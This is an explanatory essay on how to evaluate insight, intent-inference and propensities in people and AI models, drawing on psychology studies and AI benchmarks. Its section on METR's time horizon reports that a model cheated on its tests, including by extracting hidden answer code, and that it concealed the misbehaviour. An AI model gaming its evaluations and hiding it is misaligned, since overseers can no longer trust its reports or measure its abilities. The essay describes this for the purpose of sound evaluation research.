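The solver has changed how the problem is represented. At first, each stage of the problem was a picture of a board with dominoes on it, and now it is a pair of numbers. The solver has gained no new information from outside, because the colours were visible from the start, and hasn't examined more arrangements, because the argument doesn't require examining any.

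Computers face the same obstacle. John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. If a program uses his logical formulation and a standard method called resolution, the length of the proof grows exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs are possible if the program can add variables, which is roughly the formal equivalent of introducing a new concept.

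Shmuel Winograd found a proof that counts dominoes instead of using colour. An odd number of vertical dominoes must cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The number of horizontal dominoes is odd for the same reason, so the total is even, but covering the board takes 31. An experimenter who wants to supply "the key idea", or to check whether a model found it, may therefore have several to choose from.

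### Two accounts of insight

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explains insight as a change in how a person represents a problem. Past experience shapes how people first see a problem, and if that first view is a poor one, they run out of ideas and reach an impasse. The impasse ends when they notice a feature they had ignored (elaboration), interpret something differently (re-encoding) or drop an assumption the problem doesn't require (constraint relaxation). They then think of new moves, and if the solution is only a step or two away, it seems to arrive all at once.

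On the chessboard, noticing the colours is elaboration, and treating a domino as "one white and one black" instead of as a shape is re-encoding. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) uses two puzzles that give further examples. In one, a prisoner whose rope is half as long as he needs divides it in half, ties the parts together and escapes. The solver has to re-encode "in half" as lengthwise. In the other, a gardener must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others, which is impossible on flat ground but possible if one tree stands on a mound.

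The rival view is that people solve such puzzles by the same slow, controlled and effortful thinking they use for any others. According to Shurkova (2019), in *Examining Validity of Aha! Ratings as a Construct of Insight*, psychologists call this the "business-as-usual" theory. On this view, the sudden feeling accompanies an ordinary search of memory and possible moves.

The two views are closer than they sound, because a person can also search among representations of a problem instead of arrangements. Someone stuck on the chessboard might think about edges, then corners, then colours. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the idea of using colours came suddenly or was the tenth one they tried.

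Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba raised a more direct objection in 1981. They gave people the clue that supposedly contained the insight and found that it did not ensure a solution. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle may require other steps as well as the insight. If so, a solver can have the key idea and still fail, which complicates any experiment that supplies that idea as a hint.

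### Two studies of people

Metcalfe and Wiebe tested whether solutions come suddenly by asking people how close they felt to an answer. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a line from "cold" to "hot". In the main comparison, 39 students gave usable ratings for insight puzzles and school algebra. Their ratings tended to climb gradually before they solved an algebra problem but changed little before they solved a puzzle.

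The difference was only a tendency. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured it with a rank correlation called gamma, which would be 1 if a person's ratings always rose more steeply on the algebra problems. The average was 0.35, which means that if we pair each algebra problem a person solved with each puzzle they solved, the ratings rose more steeply on the algebra problem in about two thirds of the pairs, leaving out ties.

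The students also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. Their rankings predicted success in algebra (gamma 0.40) but hardly at all on the puzzles (0.08). The puzzles did differ in difficulty, since the share of students who solved each one predicted an individual's success well (0.77).

Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that their criterion for choosing insight problems was "not well defined", and they propose using the ratings to define insight instead. A problem would count as an insight problem for a person if that person's ratings stayed low until the solution appeared. On this definition, nobody could permanently label the questions in a benchmark, because the same question may require insight from one solver but not from another. Chess experts, for example, do better than others on the mutilated chessboard but have a weaker "aha" experience.

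The definition relies on a feeling, and a person might make steady progress without noticing it. Later researchers asked people which of their solutions had come by insight, and found no difference in closeness ratings between those solutions and the rest. A language model could also give ratings, but someone would first have to check whether they reflected its progress.

In *Much Ado About Aha!*, Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018) asked how people who solve insight problems differ from those who do not. They gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, four tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material and 13 tests of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. Working memory predicted 51.8% of the variation in insight problem solving (a correlation of about 0.72), and reasoning ability shared 84.6% of that variation (a correlation of about 0.92). The link with working memory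 was just as strong for problems that people said they had solved by insight as for those they had not.

Chuderski and Jastrzębski conclude that there is little unique about insight. Their result means that a score on insight problems adds little to a score from a good reasoning test when comparing people. The result is much weaker evidence about whether insight can change on its own. For example, someone told to "count the colours" does better on the chessboard problem without any improvement in working memory. Part of the correlation may also come from the other steps in each puzzle, such as keeping its conditions in mind.

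Other findings are harder to fit with this conclusion. Replying to an earlier paper by the same researchers, DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) cite substantial evidence that less deliberate control of attention helps insight. They argue in *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* that the relationship depends on the person and the situation. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* reviews many contradictory results. In one, insight problems were as closely related to working memory as other problems were, but only insight problems were related to divergent thinking.

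In at least one experiment, a heavier mental load made step-by-step solutions rarer and slower but left insight solutions mostly unaffected. This does not necessarily contradict the high correlation, which comes from comparing different people.

### Ratings of mathematics problems

FrontierMath is one of the few AI benchmarks with separate ratings for the knowledge and skills each problem requires. When Epoch AI built Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, it asked the authors to rate their problems from 1 to 5 for background knowledge, precise execution and creative problem solving. The creativity rating covers both original ideas and new ways of seeing a problem, so it corresponds only roughly to insight.

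Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, compares these ratings with the performance of a 2025 model that solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1–3.

| Rating | Correlation with the model's success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precise execution | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creative problem solving | −0.09 | 0.07 |

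The model did worse on problems that required more knowledge or more precision, but the creativity rating barely predicted its success. Epoch found the same pattern for most of the models it had tested. This doesn't show that creative problems are easy for models, because even the two larger correlations account for only about 5 or 6% of the variation, and authors may use the scale differently.

The ratings may also reflect what authors believe is new. One contributor thought the formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Someone who already knows a formula may need only recall to solve a problem that would otherwise require creativity, so Epoch AI calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible".

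Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, has meanwhile become too easy to distinguish the best models. Deep Think scored 10% on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 12 problems were fixed and seven removed. QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and in September solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Even if every problem had a creativity rating, a model that solves nearly all of them would have too few failures to compare.

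The high score also doesn't show how much insight the problems required. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of them, but Epoch's preliminary analysis, quoted in *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), suggests that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. If so, it succeeded because of the information it found rather than through insight.

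OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to many of the problems and their solutions. For GPT-5.4 Pro, at least, there was no sign that this access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems to which OpenAI had access and 55% of those that Epoch had withheld.

### A right answer without the idea

A model can also reach a correct answer by a method that requires no insight. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives an example from a 2025 school competition. The task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise about the origin and find where the original and rotated curves cross in the fourth quadrant, where x is positive and y is negative.

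Grok 4 and the other models of the time applied the formula for a rotation, substituted one equation into the other and solved an equation containing x⁴. A clever student can notice that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. A point on the mirror line does not move when reflected, so the curves cross where the original parabola meets that line:

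x² − 4 = −√3x

This is an ordinary quadratic equation, and it gives the point (1.31, −2.27). Both methods get full marks. Deep Think was the first model Epoch saw take a more conceptual route, using the fact that a rotation preserves distance from the origin. A benchmark that records only the final answer would not have shown the difference.

A wrong idea can even lead to a correct answer. In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail named Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the first row and starts again, remembering where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can cross.

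Trying one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, but three are enough. On the first, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. The insight is that this monster guarantees that the rest of its column is safe. He can get underneath it by going round its left or right side, and the single monster in the third row can block only one of these routes. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, he needs a different path.)

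Deep Think answered "3" in four of ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. Epoch chose this problem knowing that the solution was public and that the model might have seen it in training. A correct solution would therefore have been weak evidence of insight, but the failures still showed a limit of that model. These results are from 2025, so they show how to examine a solution rather than what current models can do.

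### Supplying the key idea

If a model fails a problem because it lacks an insight, telling it the key idea should help. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, models solved more problems when given a roadmap of intermediate goals, but they still failed many. Newer results suggest the effect depends on the kind of model as well as the problem.

*MathAdv* (2026) tests whether models can recognise the right mathematical knowledge and proof strategy in multiple-choice questions, and whether they can then write a complete proof in Lean. Most models could recognise the right knowledge and strategy but struggled to write the proof. The researchers gave four models hints made from the questions and their correct answers. The hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model that specialises in formal proofs.

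A correct idea is unlikely to reduce a model's understanding of a problem, so the losses presumably come from how the hint is given. *MathAdv* suggests that advice in ordinary language interferes with the formal patterns the specialised models have learned. A hint that lowers a score therefore doesn't show that the model already had the idea. It would help to include a control with an irrelevant hint of the same length, as Wang and colleagues did with roadmaps from other problems.

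*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the others on top of it. Even with this algorithm, the models began to fail at roughly the same number of discs as without it. The same happened with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping.

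The paper concludes that the models had trouble both finding a strategy and carrying out its steps. The experiment is less informative about insight, because the algorithm is famous and the models may have learned it in training. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, so even one mistake per thousand moves would ruin most attempts, even with the right method.

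A cleaner test would use problems with little left to do after the insight. Metcalfe and Wiebe chose such problems where they could, in response to the objection about clues. The mutilated chessboard is a good example, since a solver who counts the colours has almost finished.

### When the remembered trick is wrong

The chessboard puzzle has a different weakness as a test. The philosopher Max Black published it in 1946, with a hint at the solution, and many books and articles have repeated it since. A model that gives the colour argument may have discovered it or may be repeating it from a written source, in which case the test measures the model's information instead of its insight.

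One way to detect recall is to alter the puzzle so that the familiar answer or method no longer works.

| Squares removed | Squares left of each colour | Can dominoes cover the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite corners | 32 and 30 | No |
| Two corners on the same side | 31 and 31 | Yes |
| Both neighbours of one corner, and two squares of that corner's colour elsewhere | 30 and 30 | No, because the corner is cut off |

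A solver who has memorised the answer "impossible" gets the second board wrong. A solver who has memorised the rule "count the colours" gets the third wrong if they don't understand that equal numbers are necessary but not sufficient.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applies this idea to 25 well-known logic puzzles, using 149 altered versions that keep the structure of the reasoning but change superficial details and the solution. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often confidently repeated a memorised solution that no longer worked.

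*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) makes puzzles trivial instead. In one of Metcalfe and Wiebe's puzzles, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver must work out when they cover half of it (day 59). A trivial version, or "unpuzzle", might ask when they cover all of it. Every model tested did much better on the original puzzles than on the 97 unpuzzles, and some wrong answers nearly reproduced the original's solution. To separate the logic from the familiar wording, the researchers also had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings. If a model solves the rewritten version but not the recognisable one, it can do the reasoning, and its error comes from the resemblance to the original puzzle.

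This problem persisted in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine leading models on genuine riddles and on questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models looked for an inventive interpretation in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% of trials with the imitations. They also chose the right kind of reasoning less often for the imitations than for the genuine riddles.

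Such errors may have another cause. A question phrased as a riddle usually does contain a trick, so a model that looks for one may have misjudged what the asker wants rather than recalled an old answer. People also carry over methods they no longer need. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 water-jar experiments, people who had practised a long method often kept using it when a much shorter one would do.

Altered puzzles are better for detecting recall than for showing insight. If a model solves the original but fails the altered version, it probably relied partly on memory to solve the original. If it solves both, it may just have read the question carefully, since many altered versions are easy.

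A model can't recall a published solution to an unsolved problem, but it may still be able to solve one without seeing it in a new way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a collection of open problems, states that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. Applying a known technique can still take insight, because someone has to see that it fits a problem where nobody had tried it. Epoch does not expect to know in advance which of its problems need a new theory, so mathematicians will have to read each solution to find out.

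## Judging what is wanted

A model that looks for a trick in a plain question may reason well but answer a different question from the one asked. Similarly, the man with the swollen calf may ask only "What's wrong with my leg?" when he also wants to know whether he can fly tomorrow, and a correct diagnosis would not tell him that.

If a doctor gives a patient the diagnosis and never mentions his flight, there are at least three possible reasons. She may wrongly think he wants only a diagnosis. She may understand what he wants but lack the ability to help, because she doesn't know how dangerous it is to fly with a clot. Or she may understand him and know the answer, but never give travel advice because a patient might sue, which is a propensity rather than a lack of ability.

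The man hears the same words in each case, so the answer alone can't show which reason applies. An experimenter could tell the doctor that the man wants to know about the flight. If she then gives good advice, she already had the ability to do so. The experimenter could also ask her what she thinks the man wants. If she mentions the flight, she understood him and kept quiet out of habit. Both checks work on language models too, although asking a model what the user wants may make it consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

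### Misreadings that tests miss

Most benchmarks state the question in full and compare the answer with a key. When the question is how many patients recovered, a model that correctly counts those who did not recover scores zero, the same as a model that miscounts, so its misreading looks like a failure of reasoning.

Other tests, such as checking a report's citations, don't detect a misreading at all. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers made questions vaguer, for example by removing a place or period, or by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". They then checked how well each report met the needs expressed in the complete question and, for two of the three agents, whether the cited documents supported its claims. Vaguer questions led to reports that met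 the asker's needs significantly less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before.

Real users often leave such details out. The same researchers collected 203 cases in which someone rewrote a question after seeing an agent's answer, and 176 of the rewrites added information.

A model may also guess a missing requirement correctly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary benchmark gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer from a model that asked about the requirement.

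### Asking or answering

Suppose a request has two possible readings, one 70% likely and the other 30%. An answer to the right reading is worth 1 to the asker, an answer to the wrong one is worth nothing, and a clarifying question costs 0.1 in time and patience. Answering the likelier reading yields 0.7 on average, while asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the likelier reading has probability p and a question costs c, answering at once is better only when

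p > 1 − c

In this case, p has to be above 90%.

The threshold rises if a wrong reading does harm, for example when an agent deletes the wrong files. If the harm is h, answering without asking is better only when p is above 1 − c/(1 + h). With h = 4 and the same c, the threshold is 98%.

The calculation assumes that the reasoner can do the task once it understands it. If it succeeds only a fraction a of the time, answering at once yields 0.7a and asking yields a − 0.1, so asking is worthwhile only when a is above one third. A weak model should therefore sometimes ask less than a strong one. When the answer is short, covering both readings is often less trouble than asking. The doctor can use one sentence to name the clot and advise against flying.

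The reasoner also has to judge the probabilities well. If it thinks a reading is 95% likely when the true figure is 70%, it will answer at once and do 0.2 worse on average than if it had asked. The downside of asking is also hard to measure. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides it into interruption, delay and loss of trust, but leaves for future work how to combine these with the benefits.

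### The InstructGPT result

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next token of web text, which is different from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and rank responses from models. They trained GPT-3 on the examples, then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further with reinforcement learning. They called the result InstructGPT.

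Raters preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two had the same architecture, and the larger one almost certainly contained more knowledge, so a model can serve users better even with less knowledge.

The training also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training made these drops much smaller. This is good evidence that how well a model serves its users can change separately from its other abilities.

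The experiment doesn't separate intent from propensity as clearly. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with the GPT-3 of the same size, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. A prompt doesn't retrain the model, so GPT-3 must already have been able to give some of the better responses, and part of its weakness was probably propensity. Raters may also have had other reasons to prefer InstructGPT. For example, in tasks that called for using only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

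### Following instructions to the letter

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests only instructions that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least 400 words or avoiding commas. Under a strict rule, the program checks the response exactly as written. Under a loose rule, it also checks versions without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and only one version has to pass. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one.

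Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what counts as funny. Their test therefore measures how well a model follows the literal wording of a request, and the model has little to infer about what the asker wants.

A model trained to satisfy stated constraints can score worse on overall quality. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model for satisfying constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its score on 58 new types of constraint from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better overall. The new constraints were also hard for leading models such as GPT-4.1, which scored below 50% on them, although by 2025 some models with only two billion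 parameters scored over 80% on IFEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice. Many models prioritize the recipe over the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to do the opposite. Someone who actually wants to make tiramisu would be better off with a recipe that repeats words.

### Requests with something missing

An agent should ask about some gaps in a request, but it can easily fill others itself. To tell them apart, Pu and colleagues remove pieces of information from a long task and run agents on it several times. If the agents always succeed, they can infer what is missing and don't need to ask. If they always fail, but in different ways, they need to ask. If they all fail in the same way, the researchers check whether the shortened request has become a different, valid task, as it would if "users between 18 and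 34" were cut to "users".

The score is the share of tasks that a model completes in at least one of three attempts. A second measure divides the improvement from asking questions by the number of questions asked. On one set of tasks with tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task when it had all the information and 38.7% when two pieces were missing. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it completed 80.6%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions, and Gemini models too few.

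Trinh and colleagues penalise both errors in a single score. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks has three to five "blockers", such as a question about "quick pit stops" that never defines quick. Precision is the share of a model's questions that concern a blocker, recall is the share of blockers it resolves by asking, and the score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

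A model that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers scores only 14.5%. The table gives results for the database tasks. The two completion columns again count a task as completed if the model succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Completed with all information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
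| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The sharp drop in completion makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because a model has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four blockers in a task only 14% of the time.

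Knowing what to ask also depends on other dimensions. Most blockers become apparent only after some exploration. When Claude Opus 4.6 no longer had tools for inspecting the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A low Ask-F1 can therefore result from too little exploration rather than unwillingness to ask.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) score separately whether an agent finished the task and whether it kept to the rules its user had in mind. They ran five models with four harnesses on 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the rules unclear, one at a time. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73, so a test of completion alone would have missed nearly all of their effect.

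Part of that 73-point drop comes from missing information rather than poor judgement. In some versions, the researchers removed a rule entirely but still penalised agents for breaking it. An agent with good judgement might guess that it shouldn't open a file of passwords, but it can't guess an arbitrary rule.

The two studies of missing information seem to disagree about whether vague wording is worse than saying nothing. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" can be more harmful than leaving the detail out, because the agent confidently picks a file instead of noticing that it hasn't been told which one. In *AM-Bench*, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. But nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment, so stopping to ask often meant failing. The researchers estimated that with complete answers, missing goals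 would have been less harmful than ambiguous ones.

### Research taste

A researcher with a clear goal must still decide which experiment to run next. AI researchers call this kind of judgement "taste". Taste can also include choosing which problem to work on, but the two tests below fix the goal in advance, so they measure something close to good evaluation during search.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) collects 502 points at which an agent's work could go in two directions and the record shows which turned out better. A model sees the work up to that point and chooses a direction. It answers twice, with the options in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first option would score zero. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Its accuracy barely changed between the lowest and highest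 reasoning effort settings, falling by 0.2 points.

A perfect score may be impossible, because at some of these points perhaps nobody could have known which direction was better. Average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after much more work. Human reviewers nearly always agreed with the answer key, but they had seen how each direction turned out.

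Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure taste by how much computing time a researcher's experiments need. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This separates taste from programming skill in much the same way as an intervention experiment. The score is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a given result / model's computing time to reach it

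If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), relative to the best human attempt on each of eight AI research tasks.

The trend depends heavily on the scoring rule. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final results relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

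### A time horizon that depends on cheating

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts.

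| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. According to Transformer, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would presumably put it above both.

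Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overstates its ability, since copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

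A better estimate of ability would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompt wording can affect how often models cheat.

Sol may have cheated in some cases because it misjudged what the testers wanted and thought a high score was the whole aim. But METR also reports that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding.

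Refusals create a milder form of the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data instead of a failure. The choice made little difference here, since comparing everyone on the other seven tasks gave a multiplier of 2.25.

### Measuring propensity

The usual models in item response theory assume that more ability never lowers the chance of success. That assumption doesn't suit propensities, because a reasoner can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an "ideal band" and model the chance of success as

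P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a determines how sharply the chance of success falls near the limits, and A scales the highest chance to 1. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes an ordinary model of ability.

One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so only a model between these extremes makes the best choice. There is also an ideal range for how readily a model asks questions. GPT-5.2 fell on one side of it and the Gemini models fell on the other.

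The researchers measured four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They told twelve models to lean one way or the other, to varying degrees. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. An experimenter can therefore often change a propensity with a prompt alone.

They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They scored predictors by the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, predictors using ratings of the abilities each question required scored 0.67 to 0.69 on average. Adding a rating for answering beyond one's knowledge raised this by less than 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised the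 score by 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not been trained on. When it had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which was not statistically significant.

These gains are far smaller than the 24-fold spread in Sol's time horizon. Exam questions give a model few ways to behave differently, while a long programming task gives it many chances to take a shortcut. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also expect propensities to matter more in long tasks, but they have not tested this.

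### When reasonable askers differ

Suppose 100 people ask for a summary of the same report, and 70 want a paragraph while 30 want two pages. If the answer key is based on the majority's preference, a model that always writes a paragraph gets full marks, although only 70 people get the length they want. A model that asks about length could satisfy all 100, but would fail a test that requires a summary in the first reply.

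A benchmark can avoid such disputes by leaving out the items that cause them. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of items, such as brand designs, and keeps only those on which at least 60% of a panel of three or more experts agree. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the cases in which a good judge would notice that people want different things.

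Another approach is to score each answer against what that particular asker wanted, as the study of deep research agents did by using the complete question. This is fair if the context contains a clue or the model can ask. Otherwise, the model loses marks for lacking information it had no way of getting.

An experimenter could also ask the model how likely each reading is and compare its estimates with what many askers wanted. If 70% of them wanted the short summary, an estimate of 70% would be correct, even though the model couldn't tell which individuals wanted the long one. This would test how well the model understands askers without rewarding lucky guesses, but it would not show whether the model uses that understanding when it answers.

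The choice of raters also matters. Ouyang and colleagues say they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than on human values in general. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few people. The researchers left open how well it would serve broader groups of users or handle requests where people disagree about the right response.

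## How one dimension can stand in for another

A model that can't tell whether someone wants a paragraph or two pages can ask, which replaces judgement about what the person wants with information. Many other pairs of dimensions allow this kind of substitution, which is one reason two reasoners with different strengths can get the same score.

A faster model can do more search in the same time. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and has time for only one before a deadline. With a chip that runs it 20 times as fast, the model can make 20 attempts, which raises its chance of success to 64% if the attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a right answer.

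Search can recover a forgotten fact. Someone who has forgotten the rule for the sum of a polygon's angles can cut a hexagon into four triangles and get 4 × 180° = 720°. Knowledge can also replace the derivation, since anyone who remembers the rule doesn't need to draw the triangles. Some chess programs use tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so they can look up a result that might otherwise take a search dozens of moves deep.

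Insight can stand in for speed by shortening a search. Ten decisions with three options each allow 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. A solver who notices that the first five decisions have no effect on the last five can solve each half separately and examine only 3^5 + 3^5 = 486 combinations. Without that insight, she would have to work about 120 times as fast to finish in the same time.

### Looking further or judging better

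A chess program can rarely follow a game to its end, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. The simplest way to score a position is to count the pieces. Suppose White can give up a knight to expose the black king and force checkmate seven moves later. A program that only counts pieces will reject the sacrifice unless it looks far enough ahead to find the checkmate. A program that also gives enough weight to an exposed king may choose the sacrifice after looking only two moves ahead.

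A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two turns further ahead (one by each player) multiplies the number of positions to examine by 35² = 1,225. Programs can skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces the multiplier to about 35. If better judgement lets a program choose equally good moves while looking two turns less far ahead, it helps at least as much as a 35-fold increase in speed.

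Either ability, if perfect, would make the other unnecessary. A program that scored positions perfectly would only have to compare the positions one move away, and one that could follow every line to the end of the game would need no scores, because the rules determine who has won.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation during play can substitute for a given amount of computation in training. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. The models were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. A neural network scores positions and suggests moves, and a search uses the network to look ahead. More training improves the network, and more computation during play allows a larger search.

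On a 9 by 9 board, a model with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. More training can no longer replace search once the search is down to a single position.

Training uses compute once, while search uses it at every move, so the better choice depends on how much the model will play. If the original training takes 1 unit of compute and all the search the model will ever do takes S units, ten times the training changes the total from 1 + S to 10 + S/15, which is lower once S exceeds about 9.6.

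Hex is a clear example because its rules contain everything there is to know about the game, so extra training improves judgement of positions instead of adding facts about the world. Jones also wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might indicate that a model had found a key insight. Performance improved smoothly, although many small insights at different times could also produce a smooth curve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

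### Exchange rates for language models

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a small language model with extra test-time compute could beat a model with about 14 times as many parameters. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. The small model could make many attempts at each problem, either by revising its answers or by searching with the help of a second model trained to score each step. The larger model gave one answer to each.

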